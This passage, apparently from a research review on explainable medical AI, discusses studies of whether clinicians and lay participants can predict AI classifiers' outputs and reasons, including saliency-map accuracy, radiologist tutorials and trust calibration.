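| 3, Alzheimer's | −29% (0) | −21% (+2) | +<1% (+4) | +31% (+5) | +18% (+7) |
| 4, Alzheimer's | −34% (−1) | −8% (+2) | −8% (+3) | +20% (+7) | +30% (+8) |
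| 5, normal | +12% (+1) | −25% (+1) | +1% (+1) | +37% (+3) | −25% (−2) |

Participants named a group 62 times, and the sign they expected matched the AI's 49 times (79%). But 27 of those matches were for neuropsychological tests and biomarkers in the two patients with Alzheimer's disease. Any dementia specialist would give those reasons for the diagnosis itself, so the matches are weak evidence that participants had learned how the AI worked.

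They were less successful with reasons that a specialist would find surprising. Demographics had the largest influence of any group on the fourth patient's result, and only one participant mentioned them. Nobody named imaging for the second patient, although it supplied almost a quarter of the influence. (Participants may have thought the question was only about features that supported the diagnosis, which would explain why they rarely named opposing ones.)

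In five answers about the last three patients, participants said imaging supported the diagnosis when the AI's explanation counted it against the diagnosis. Tekkesinoglu and Pudas suggest that participants overestimated how much the AI relied on scans. Some may have formed this view during the first five cases, since one participant complained then that the AI relied "too much" on hippocampal volume. Each feature's influence changes from patient to patient, so five examples can easily be misleading.

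Participants also rated how much they agreed with the reasons they had attributed to the AI. Every rating was between 5 (neutral) and 10. They had earlier seen the AI give some reasons they rejected, yet they mostly expected it to use reasons they found acceptable. This looks like belief projection about the AI's reasons rather than its answers, although the question may also have encouraged participants to defend what they had just written.

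### Were the AI's listed reasons its real ones?

The comparison assumes that the explanations describe the AI correctly, but they may not. For every patient in the table, the supporting percentages add up to about 50, and so do the opposing ones. Raw changes in probability would rarely balance this closely. The researchers normalised the influences before displaying them, and may have subtracted the average influence when they did. If so, a minus sign could mean only that a group supported the diagnosis less than the average group did, and some participants whose answers did not match the explanations may have been right.

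Another problem is that the cognitive test scores also determine which patients are neighbours. The explanation method removed the scores from the patient's values but apparently left the links in place. If so, it missed any influence the scores had through the neighbours. Participants named cognitive tests 12 times, and the table may understate how often they were right.

Tekkesinoglu and Pudas compared their method with SHAP, a widely used way of dividing a prediction among its inputs. The correlation between the two methods was 0.92 to 0.94 across the test records. For one patient with Alzheimer's disease, however, a positive tau test counted against the diagnosis under SHAP but not under their method.

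The researchers' tests of the whole network show its reliance on each group more clearly. When they trained it without the biomarkers, accuracy fell from 80% to 53%. Leaving out either demographics or imaging lowered it only to 79%. Participants named biomarkers more often than any other group, so they were right about what mattered most overall, even if they could not say how biomarkers affected the prediction for each patient.

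### What asking for reasons adds

A correct prediction can rest on a false belief about the AI. Two participants correctly predicted that the AI would diagnose MCI in the first patient, but they expected the neuropsychological tests to support that diagnosis. According to the explanation, those tests counted against the diagnosis more than any other factor. Their predictions alone would have suggested that they understood the AI. The same belief might have led them to a wrong prediction for another patient.

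For this reason, *Micro-entries* (2020) recommends combining predictions with confidence ratings and written explanations. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) gives similar advice and warns that people who do well on one test of a mental model may do badly on another. The Alzheimer's survey asked participants for written reasons but not for confidence ratings on their predictions of the AI. Such ratings could have shown whether participants knew they were guessing about the patients without Alzheimer's disease.

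The researchers left out the 20 wrong predictions, which probably made participants' understanding look better than it was. People with a mistaken idea of the AI's reasons are more likely to predict the wrong diagnosis, so the comparison tends to exclude them. It also overrepresents the two patients with Alzheimer's disease, who account for 40% of all the predictions but 57% of those in the comparison.

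The wrong predictions might also have been the most informative. Thirteen times, a participant expected the AI to classify a patient with MCI as normal. One participant might have thought that it would ignore a slightly low memory score, and another that it would give great weight to a negative amyloid test, so the two would need different corrections. The survey asked for reasons for these predictions too, so researchers could compare those reasons with the AI's explanations without recruiting anyone new.

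## Predicting a classifier correctly without knowing its rule

Some of the Alzheimer's experts predicted the AI's diagnosis correctly while being wrong about its reasons. Baer and colleagues examined this mismatch between prediction and understanding in an experiment with 200 people, using computer-generated curves and a simulated AI instead of medical images and a real classifier. Nobody has expert knowledge of random curves, so participants could not do well by just giving their own diagnosis. The researchers also wrote the AI's rule, so they could check whether participants had found it. They mainly wanted to learn whether more accurate explanations make an AI easier to predict.

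### A peak or valley in a random curve

Baer and colleagues built each curve from a random walk of 200 points, in which every point lies a small random step above or below the one before. They then added a bump, 30 points wide, at a random position. The AI labeled the curve Class A if the bump pointed up, forming a peak, and Class B if it pointed down, forming a valley. The labels came directly from this rule rather than from a trained network, so the AI never made an error.

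The bump was 1 unit high, but the random walk's steps of 0.15 units typically add up to a drift of about 0.8 units over 30 points. The curves therefore had other peaks and valleys of similar size, and participants needed help to find the one that mattered. A heatmap, the equivalent of a saliency map for a curve, highlighted a stretch as important to the AI's classification. It showed participants where to look but not which class to choose, because it coloured peaks and valleys the same way.

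The researchers varied explanation correctness, defined here as the share of the highlighted stretch that overlapped the bump. Each participant saw only one of four levels (100%, 85%, 70% or 55%). The researchers lowered correctness by moving the highlight left or right at random. At 55%, the highlight was off by 13 or 14 points, so it covered about half of the bump and almost as much ordinary curve.

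Participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, predicted the AI's label for 20 training curves with feedback and 20 test curves without it. The heatmap stayed on the screen throughout. The curves were split evenly between the two classes, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time on average.

### Misplaced highlights prevented learning

| Explanation correctness | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
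|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Baer and colleagues planned five comparisons and decided that a drop of 10 percentage points, or two more errors in 20, would matter in practice. Compared with the 100% group, accuracy was 14.6 points lower in the 70% group (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2) and 16.5 points lower in the 55% group (9.0 to 24.0). Accuracy was 8.1 points lower in the 70% group than in the 85% group (1.9 to 14.2). It was 6.6 points lower in the 85% group than in the 100% group, but this comparison was inconclusive, with an interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

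Between 70% and 55%, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points. But the 70% group was only 4.4 points above chance, which is 50%, so a 10-point drop would have required people to do worse than guessing. The researchers suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further inaccuracy makes no difference, but the results are equally compatible with a steady decline that stops when accuracy reaches chance.

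Scores in the 100% group differed widely, which the group's average doesn't show. Twenty-three of its 51 members predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly, which someone guessing would do about six times in a thousand. If those 23 averaged 90%, the other 28 must have averaged about 52%. So some people learned to predict the AI while others learned almost nothing, even though the heatmap was always in the right place. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody scored above 75%, and the standard deviation of scores was only slightly larger than the roughly 11 points expected if everyone had guessed.

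Misplaced highlights may have confused participants because half a peak looks like half a valley. A highlight too far left on a peak covers a part where the curve climbs, and so does one too far right on a valley. Participants would then have seen similar shapes highlighted under different labels. Every group had a heatmap, so nobody knows whether the misplaced highlights made people do worse than they would have without them or just didn't help.

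### Naming the pattern

After the test, Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern they thought the AI used, and counted any answer that referred to local peaks or valleys as correct. Only 37 of the 200 gave such an answer. Many others named the curve's overall trend or how much it varied. Twenty-three described only the heatmap.

The 100% group shows most clearly how naming the pattern relates to predicting the label:

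| Test accuracy, 100% group | Named the right pattern | Named something else | Named no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or higher | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Below 80% | 2 | 22 | 4 |

Fourteen people, or 27% of the group, named the pattern, and 12 of them scored at least 80% on prediction. Another 11 people scored that high without naming it. So 52% of the high scorers named the pattern, compared with 7% of the rest.

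The 85% group fits this less well. Seventeen people named the pattern, more than in the 100% group, yet only eight of them reached 80% on the test. Some may have known to look for a peak or valley but been unable to pick out the right one. Others may have understood less than their answers suggested, since a passing mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

The opposite error is also possible, because an abstract shape is hard to describe and some of the 11 good predictors who failed to name the pattern may have recognised it. Others may have held a false belief that usually gave the right answer. For example, a participant might have thought the AI checks whether the highlighted stretch is higher than the part just before it. A peak raises the curve and a valley lowers it, so this belief would produce the correct label for most curves.

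People evidently can predict correctly with false beliefs of this kind. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked 1,250 people to work out how an algorithm had ranked a feed of social media posts. Each participant saw one of 25 algorithms and predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. Those who described its rule exactly were right 97.5% of the time. But 8% of all participants scored at least 80% even though the rule they described had little or nothing in common with the real one. For instance, one algorithm ranked posts only by likes, but people often thought that retweets, replies or views mattered. Popular posts tend to have more of all four, so the mistake had little effect on accuracy.

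### When people felt that they understood

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group. Those last two groups had 98 people in total. About 38 of them agreed, but only six of the 98 had named the right pattern.

Participants rated five statements about matters such as how helpful and complete the explanations were. Across the whole experiment, the correlation between these ratings and prediction accuracy was at most 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations were higher in the 100% group, ranging from 0.28 to 0.43. When the researchers split that group at a score of 80%, the ratings were still weakly correlated with accuracy among the higher scorers (0.21 to 0.33), but not among the lower scorers (−0.15 to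 0.10).

It is not surprising that ratings and accuracy were unrelated in the 70% and 55% groups, because if most people are guessing, the differences between their scores are mostly luck. The 85% group is more informative, because some of its members predicted well, yet most of the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison within the 100% group is between only 23 and 28 people, and dividing people by their scores tends to weaken any correlation. Still, it suggests that people who have failed to understand an AI often don't know it. The Alzheimer's experts also felt that the explanations had helped them understand the AI, but their predictions did not support this.

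### Saliency maps with better technical scores

Developers rarely test explanations on people. They usually compute a score for how correct an explanation is and assume that methods with higher scores will help users more. Colin and colleagues found reason to doubt this in experiments with three sets of images, which showed wolves, foxes, and leaves from two plant families that laypeople could not easily tell apart.

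The researchers gave each saliency map a technical score by removing the pixels it marked as most important and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. A large fall suggests that those pixels mattered. They measured a method's usefulness by dividing the prediction accuracy of people who had studied its maps by that of people who had studied the same images without maps. Across six methods, those with better technical scores did not tend to be more useful. In both experiments where maps helped, on the wolves and the leaves, some of the least useful methods had among the best technical scores.

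The same method could also help a lot in one experiment and little in another. The simplest method, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, was among the most useful for leaves (13% better than no maps) and among the least useful for wolves (6%). Hospitals may therefore find that a type of map that works for one kind of scan doesn't work for another.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, reached a similar result with 166 technology graduates and three types of map. Guided Backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, did best on four of seven technical measures. But people who saw Grad-CAM maps, which show broad patches of colour, gave the most accurate estimates of how often the classifier was right. Their estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21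 for LIME. When participants judged which individual images the classifier would label correctly, they were wrong 37% of the time with Grad-CAM and 40% with LIME, with Guided Backpropagation in between. The differences were small, and participants trusted the three types equally. Beforehand, 96% of participants had agreed that they understood how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier.

This is consistent with the experiment with curves. Colin and colleagues compared methods that differed both in accuracy and in how cluttered their maps looked, and on the wolves the least cluttered maps helped most. Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the highlight. Together, the experiments suggest that a badly wrong explanation prevents people from learning, but that other qualities may matter more than accuracy when explanations are reasonably accurate.

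Colin and colleagues also showed one group maps that were unrelated to the classifier and marked whatever was visually striking in the image. On wolves and leaves, this group predicted about as well as people who saw no maps. On foxes, it did about 10 points worse in the final test but not in the earlier ones. The irrelevant maps seem to have been mostly useless rather than harmful, though people can recognise a wolf without a map, unlike the bump in a curve.

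### What a prediction score says about a mental model

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, treat understanding as a set of separate abilities, including predicting a system's output, changing it on purpose and explaining it. They point out that a person can learn to predict outputs just by watching inputs and outputs, without knowing what connects them. A high score on a prediction test therefore shows that a person's mental model gives the right answers on cases like those in the test, but several different mental models may do that.

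Suppose a pneumothorax classifier responds only to chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to let the air out. One radiologist knows this, while another believes the classifier detects the air itself.

| X-ray | Prediction if she thinks it detects air | Prediction if she knows it detects drains | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and a drain | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Neither | Negative | Negative | Negative |
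| Air, no drain | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Drain, no air | Negative | Positive | Positive |

If nine in ten test X-rays show either both air and a drain or neither, the radiologist with the false belief will predict the classifier's output correctly in 90% of cases. She will predict it wrongly for every untreated pneumothorax, where a missed diagnosis would do the most harm. A researcher who looked only at her overall score would conclude that she understood the classifier well.

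A low score is also ambiguous. The person has no mental model she can apply reliably, but she may still know the rule. Nine people in the 85% group named the right pattern but scored below 80%. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, people who had worked out the rule rarely had trouble applying it. This is harder for a radiologist, who may know that a classifier misses faint lines but be unable to judge how faint a line has to be for the classifier to miss it.

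Some people also fail because the relevant feature never occurs to them. In a study by Popowski and colleagues, people predicted algorithms that simply counted commas or first-person pronouns much less accurately than a far more complex language model that ranked posts by writing quality. The researchers argue that people can predict even a complex algorithm if it follows a single familiar idea and applies it as they would. Accuracy averaged 85% for the algorithms that met these conditions and 54% for the rest. By that reasoning, people would struggle to predict a skin cancer app that relies on grooves in the surrounding skin, however simple its rule.

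### Tests that would separate the possibilities

Researchers could begin by removing the explanation during the test, as Colin and colleagues did. In the experiment with curves, the heatmap showed participants where to look on every test curve, so someone who scored 90% with it might have scored 50% without it.

Testing people on new cases will not reveal a false belief about the classifier's rule if that belief leads to the same predictions as the true rule. To detect the false belief, researchers need to choose or create cases where the predictions differ, like those in the last two rows of the table. One way is counterfactual simulation, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes. Researchers show people an input with the AI's output and an explanation, then alter the input and ask them to predict the new output.

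This test would work well with the curves. Researchers could take a curve with a valley and raise everything from the start of the highlighted stretch onwards by 2 units. The valley would remain, so the AI would still label the curve Class B. But the highlighted stretch would now be higher than the part before it, so a participant who relies on that comparison would predict Class A. With X-rays, researchers could digitally remove a chest drain and ask a radiologist whether the classifier's label will change. They could also ask her what she would alter to change the label, which requires her to know what the classifier responds to.

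Asking people to state the rule takes less work, but some know more than they can put into words, and others repeat words they don't fully understand. Baer and colleagues suggest having participants think aloud as they predict, or interviewing them afterwards. A person who describes the rule, applies it to altered cases and predicts them correctly has probably understood it. If she can do only one of these, her failures on the others show what she is missing.

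### How far this applies to clinicians

We can learn little about hospitals from this experiment's percentages. Participants spent about 12 minutes on an unfamiliar task for £3, whereas a radiologist may use the same classifier for years. The simulated AI followed one simple rule, while a real one may combine many features. Real saliency maps can also be wrong in other ways, such as highlighting several scattered areas.

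The finding that people can predict an AI without being able to state its rule probably applies to diagnostic classifiers, perhaps more strongly. Clinicians can often predict a classifier's output by making the diagnosis themselves, a shortcut that Baer and colleagues deliberately removed. A clinician's high score is therefore weaker evidence that she has learned the classifier's rule than the same score would be in the experiment with curves.

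Expertise could help or hinder clinicians in using an explanation. A radiologist might notice that a highlight is just beside a suspicious line and allow for the error, or she might find a medical reason for a highlight that is misplaced. The experiment could not test what happens when an accurate explanation reveals bad reasoning, because the simulated AI was always right. If a classifier relies on chest drains, an accurate map will highlight the drain, and a radiologist could wrongly blame the map instead of the classifier. Baer and colleagues propose studying such cases by varying the accuracy of the AI and of its explanations separately.

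Clinicians may also not be looking for a rule. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed the development of an AI that estimates a child's risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how it worked, but the clinicians mainly wanted to compare its output with their own assessment. Comparing the two is a sensible way to check a single result. Over time, it would also teach clinicians how often the AI agrees with them, but they would need to investigate the disagreements to learn what causes them.

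## Teaching radiologists what to expect from a lung nodule system

A hospital could tell clinicians in advance where a classifier tends to fail, rather than leave them to learn this from disagreements with it. Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, tried this with 20 participants from seven Dutch medical centres. After a short tutorial, the participants scored much better on a test of what an AI could and could not do. The researchers did not ask them to predict its output for any scan. Experiments outside medicine suggest that people who can describe an AI's weaknesses often fail to recognise them in new cases.

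The AI looks for lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may be early cancer. One neural network finds suspected nodules, and another estimates the probability that each is malignant. The radiologist sees a mark on each nodule, a benign or malignant label, and a confidence rating of low, medium or high. Sixteen participants were radiologists (half of them chest specialists), one was a nuclear radiologist and three were trainees.

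Ewals and colleagues wrote two versions of the tutorial, both using the same three scans, which included obvious cancers, nodules the AI had missed and harmless spots it had marked. The informative version explained the AI's abilities and common pitfalls step by step. The reflective version added four questions, with feedback on whether the participant's expectations were correct. Half the participants later saw the AI's output on its own, and the other half also saw an explanation listing each nodule's diameter, solidity, margin and location. Each of the four combinations of tutorial and output had five participants.

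Each participant then read seven new scans, all from patients with lung cancer. They reported the nodules they found, estimated the probability of cancer and recommended a follow-up, first alone and then with the AI's output. The AI marked one to five nodules per scan, including at least one real nodule on every scan and at least one false one on four of the seven.

### Eleven questions about the AI

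Ewals and colleagues measured participants' mental models with 11 questions about the AI's abilities and limits, five on finding nodules and six on predicting malignancy. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "I do not know", and got a point for each correct answer. They took the test before the tutorial, after it and again after the seven scans.

The average score rose from 5.7 to 8.6. Someone who guessed "yes" or "no" every time would average 5.5, so the radiologists began at about chance, although some may have known more but answered "I do not know" when unsure. Both versions of the tutorial raised scores. The reflective questions made no significant difference, but with ten people per version, the researchers could easily have missed a small benefit. No group took the test twice without a tutorial, so having seen the test questions before may explain a little of the gain.

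Using the AI on seven scans did not significantly change participants' mental model scores, which Ewals and colleagues take as a reason to provide tutorials. But seven scans is very little practice. Radiologists who compare an AI's marks with their own also learn only where the two differ, unless someone tells them which was right. Folke and colleagues gave this feedback after each prediction in the pneumothorax experiment.

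### Explanations that lowered trust

Participants also rated 12 statements such as "This model is trustworthy" from 1 to 5. The tutorials did not significantly change these ratings. After the seven scans, trust had fallen among participants who saw explanations, but not significantly among those who saw only the output.

Some participants explained that they had noticed the AI giving different malignancy predictions for nodules with the same listed size and shape. They evidently expected nodules with the same description to get the same prediction, which is a reasonable way to predict a classifier from its explanations. But the participants didn't know that two expert radiologists had written the descriptions by hand to simulate an explanation. The AI calculated its estimates from the scan, where two nodules with the same description could still look different.

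Ewals and colleagues suggest that the loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the AI's performance may have been inconsistent. But the participants could not have learned this from the descriptions, which played no part in the calculation. They blamed the AI when the rule the explanations had given them failed to predict its output.

Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations significantly affected how often participants took the AI's advice. After seeing its output, they changed the number of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, the probability of cancer in 32 and the follow-up in 12. Most changes were towards caution, such as adding a nodule or recommending an earlier scan. Correct follow-up recommendations rose from 94 to 100. Because every patient had cancer, the study could not show whether participants who understood the AI better would be better at rejecting false alarms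 in healthy people. It also could not show whether a tutorial changes how radiologists use advice, because every participant had one.

### Knowing the limits and predicting one output

A radiologist could answer all 11 questions correctly and still be unable to predict what the AI will do with the next scan. Suppose she learns that it misses 30% of the nodules that touch the lining of the lung. Her best prediction for each such nodule is still that the AI will find it, because that will be right 70% of the time. She would have predicted the same without the tutorial, and she will not foresee any of the misses. Learning about a weakness changes the best yes-or-no prediction only if the AI fails on more than half of the cases. To do better, she would have to know what distinguishes the nodules it misses from those it finds.

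General knowledge of where the system tends to miss nodules, which oversight laws also require, is useful even if a radiologist can't predict individual misses. If she searches the lining of the lung carefully on every scan, she can catch nodules the AI misses there.

The confidence ratings in the Dutch study had a similar limitation. Beside each malignant label, the screen showed the share of such labels that are correct, which was 25% at low confidence, 30% at medium and 38% at high. For benign labels, the figures were 94%, 97% and over 99%. These percentages estimate the probability of cancer given the AI's label, whereas forward simulation requires the probability of the label given the image. A radiologist might remember that high-confidence malignant labels are wrong 62% of the time and still not know which nodules will get one. Participants also found the percentages hard to interpret.

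Ewals and colleagues could have tested prediction with very little extra work. Their participants read every scan before seeing the AI's output, so the researchers could have asked them then which nodules the AI would mark and how it would label them. If they had also asked for predictions on other scans before the tutorial, they would have learned whether the 2.9-point gain on the test came with better predictions.

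### Where clinicians' expectations come from

Many radiologists never take a tutorial like this one and form their expectations in other ways. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had each used chest X-ray AI for four years. They relied partly on their clinical training, which had taught them that calcifications, blood vessels and external devices can look like disease. One said that radiologists "can already guess where false positives are likely to occur". They also wanted to know the AI's sensitivity and specificity, the shares of diseased and healthy cases that it labels correctly. As they used the AI, they learned which findings it often got wrong and rechecked those.

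Neither training nor experience teaches radiologists about all of an AI's likely errors. A radiologist who uses her training to predict those errors is assuming that the AI misreads the same things people do. That works for a nipple shadow that resembles a nodule, but it would not have led a dermatologist to expect that skin grooves would affect the classifiers in DeGrave and colleagues' audit. Experience teaches radiologists only about the errors they notice. If they and the AI both miss a certain kind of nodule, they will go on believing that the AI detects such nodules well.

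The interviewers propose a training course covering how the AI produces its outputs, where it is reliable, what data its developers used and how to read its results. They did not test whether any of this knowledge led to correct predictions. Participants in Ewals and colleagues' study also asked for more information about the training data and how the developers had defined the ground truth.

Interviews before and after a hospital introduces an AI can show whether staff expected the right problems. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 NHS staff in Glasgow, most of them radiologists or radiographers, before their hospitals began using qXR. This program flags chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer so that radiologists can read them sooner. The researchers interviewed 14 of the 16 again at least five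 months after the program arrived.

Most staff had expected the software to produce too many false positives, and afterwards they said it did. They had also predicted that they would tolerate some false alarms in exchange for missing fewer cancers, but few of them found the actual level acceptable. One radiologist said that about 90% of what the software flagged was not significant, and that checking it might reduce the X-rays they reported from 1,500 a week to 1,400.

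Knowing that a system produces "too many false positives" helps a radiologist predict a particular output only if they know which kinds of image tend to cause them. One Glasgow radiologist had noticed that the software sometimes wrongly flagged the hilum, the area where airways and blood vessels enter the lung, in young people. This radiologist could probably have predicted some of the false alarms, but still asked for a second opinion on such X-rays, which they would have called normal without the AI.

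These are impressions rather than measurements, and people who expect false alarms may be quicker to notice and remember them. Steel and colleagues plan to publish the software's measured performance separately. But other radiology staff have had similar experiences. In *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (2026), radiologists were cautiously willing to use an AI but lost trust in it because of its false positives and excessive output. One trainee called it "too junior at the moment". *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) found that radiographers and students trusted an imperfect AI less after seeing its feedback. People in both studies learned that the AI made mistakes, but their lower trust does not mean that they knew which images it would get wrong.

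### Physicians who overestimated an AI

Asking doctors to think about an AI's accuracy does not necessarily make their expectations more realistic. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written medical histories, without images. Each history came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI that questions patients on a tablet. The list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. The researchers had ten of the physicians decide for every case whether the correct diagnosis was on the list, hoping this would help them trust the AI appropriately.

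The ten physicians who judged the AI's lists were right in 123 of 200 decisions, or 61.5%. Accepting every list would have scored 50%. They accepted 87 of the 100 lists that contained the correct diagnosis, but also 64 of the 100 that did not. Afterwards, they typically estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the ten physicians who had not judged the lists typically estimated it at 45%. The AI's actual accuracy was 45.1% on the 381 patient records from which the researchers chose their cases.

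Sakamoto and colleagues conclude that the physicians who judged the lists overestimated the AI by about 30%. These physicians' estimate of 72.5% was 27 percentage points above the AI's accuracy on the 381 records and 22.5 points above its accuracy on the 20 cases they saw. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Sakamoto and colleagues call 72.5% a mean, but the individual answers they report are too low for that. The figure is probably a median, which would be little affected by the one physician in the group who put the AI's accuracy at only 10%.

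The ten physicians may have overestimated the AI's accuracy because they remembered how often a list had looked right to them. They accepted 151 of the 200 lists, or 75.5%, which is close to their estimate. A list of ten diagnoses will usually include something plausible, so a single label on an X-ray might be easier to reject. But a radiologist who judges a classifier by how often it agrees with her would make the same kind of mistake, because she would count it as correct whenever they both made the same error.

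### A formal account of learning when to defer

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe mathematically how a person might learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses from examples. They treat a person's mental model as a rule for deciding whether to let the AI answer. The person starts with a prior rule, such as deferring to the AI whenever they think their own chance of error is at least 20%. Each teaching example then replaces the prior rule only for cases that resemble it.

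Let *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) be how similar a new case *z* seems to teaching example *z*ᵢ. The lesson from that example applies if the similarity exceeds a threshold γᵢ. If several lessons apply, they vote, with more similar examples counting for more:

support for deferring = Σ *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) over applicable lessons to defer / Σ *K*(*z*, *z*ᵢ) over all applicable lessons

The person defers if this is above one half. If no lesson applies, they use the prior.

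Suppose a tutorial shows a radiologist a nodule beside a blood vessel that the AI missed, and a faint, isolated nodule that the AI found and she missed. She learns to rely on herself for nodules like the first and on the AI for nodules like the second. A new nodule has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, so both lessons apply if their similarity thresholds are 0.5. Support for deferring to the AI is then 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 43%, so she relies on herself. If she had applied the first lesson more narrowly, with a threshold of 0.9, only the second would apply and she would defer to the AI.

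The thresholds are therefore as important as the examples. If a threshold is too low, a radiologist will apply the lesson to nodules that the AI handles well, and if it is too high, she will rarely use it. Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm chooses examples and thresholds together, each time adding the pair that would most reduce the combined errors of the person and the AI. They prove that this method achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the reduction possible with the best set of the same size. The proof assumes that people learn as the model describes and that each lesson is correct for every known case it covers.

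The rule helps radiologists judge who is more likely to be right, which is different from predicting what the AI will output. But when a finding is either present or absent, a radiologist who knows the correct diagnosis and knows that the AI will get it wrong also knows which label the AI will give.

### Half the learners found where the AI failed

Mozannar and colleagues tested their method on crowdworkers who answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. For each question, workers could give their own answer or press a button to let a simulated AI answer, without seeing its answer first. The questions covered 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on the rest.

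Fifty workers studied nine teaching examples. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether they should have deferred. They then saw two contrasting questions that showed where the lesson stopped applying, along with typical words from similar questions. Finally, they wrote down a rule for when to use the AI.

In the first group of 50 people, 25 correctly worked out which topics the AI was good or bad at. Fourteen described a type of question instead or defined the topic too broadly or narrowly, for example by writing that the AI was good at "people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In a second group of 50, who studied examples chosen with LIME and did not see the contrasting questions, only 14 found the right topics.

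Workers who wrote correct rules then scored 62.8 out of 100 on 15 new questions, compared with 53.5 for those who wrote incorrect rules. The score measured how closely their final answers matched the correct ones. Some of the difference may be because more careful workers did better at both tasks.

The workers with correct rules still used the AI badly. On the questions they handed to it, the AI scored 53.4 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47 to 60. It would have scored 46.7 if it had answered every question, so the workers chose hardly better than at random. If they had followed their rules perfectly, the score would have been close to 100 on the topics they had studied. Perhaps they misjudged which topic a question belonged to, or handed questions to the AI to save effort. They had not forgotten the rules, because their notes stayed on the screen throughout the test.

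A radiologist would have a harder task, because the simulated AI failed on whole topics, while a real classifier will miss some nodules of a certain kind and find others of the same kind.

### Measuring whether people can predict errors

Researchers usually judge this kind of teaching by whether people and the AI together give more correct answers. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that this can hide what people have learned. Someone might correctly expect the AI to fail on a question but use its answer anyway because they don't know the answer either. Stringham and colleagues propose measuring directly whether people can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong.

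In one study, 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, looked at 20 multiple-choice exam questions and said for each whether they would use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, or were uncertain. They then studied descriptions of the kinds of question the model tended to get right or wrong, and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, and the average gain was large compared with the variation between people (0.88 standard deviations). An earlier study that used the same descriptions found no improvement in the accuracy of people's final answers.

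The gain may be less impressive than it looks. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the descriptions, and the right response was to recognise this. Accuracy on these five rose from 0% to 63%. If they counted towards the overall score, they alone added about 16 percentage points, compared with a total gain of 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 for the others. The scoring also seems to have depended on whether participants applied the descriptions correctly, not on whether GPT-3.5 answered correctly. If so, it measured something closer to Ewals and colleagues' test than to forward simulation.

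Stringham and colleagues also propose two numbers for deciding which weaknesses are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fall in a group of cases. The error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer for every two right ones, and suggest that a lower minimum may make sense in medicine. Nodules and masses in Damar and Yaman's study would meet that minimum, because the classifier missed 36 and found 62, a ratio of 0.58. But this weakness would still be a poor basis for predicting individual outputs, because a radiologist who predicted a miss every time would have been right on only 37% of the nodules and masses.

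Participants also applied the descriptions to questions outside their scope. On questions about moral scenarios, the accuracy of their predictions fell from 64% to 12%. Before the teaching, they expected GPT-3.5 to fail on 16 of these questions, and afterwards on only three. They had learned that it does well on sociology, and may have thought moral questions were similar enough for the lesson to apply. In Mozannar and colleagues' terms, they had set the threshold for applying the sociology lesson too low. A radiologist who learns that an AI is reliable on solid nodules could make the same mistake with partly solid ones and stop checking them.

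## How 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own readings

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists combined AI predictions with their own readings of chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The researchers conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its output as new evidence, although it partly repeated what they had already seen in the image. To avoid this second mistake, a radiologist has to know what the AI tends to output for X-rays like the one in front of her, which is much the same knowledge that forward simulation measures.

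### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each finding. Radiologists read some X-rays on their own, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI received.

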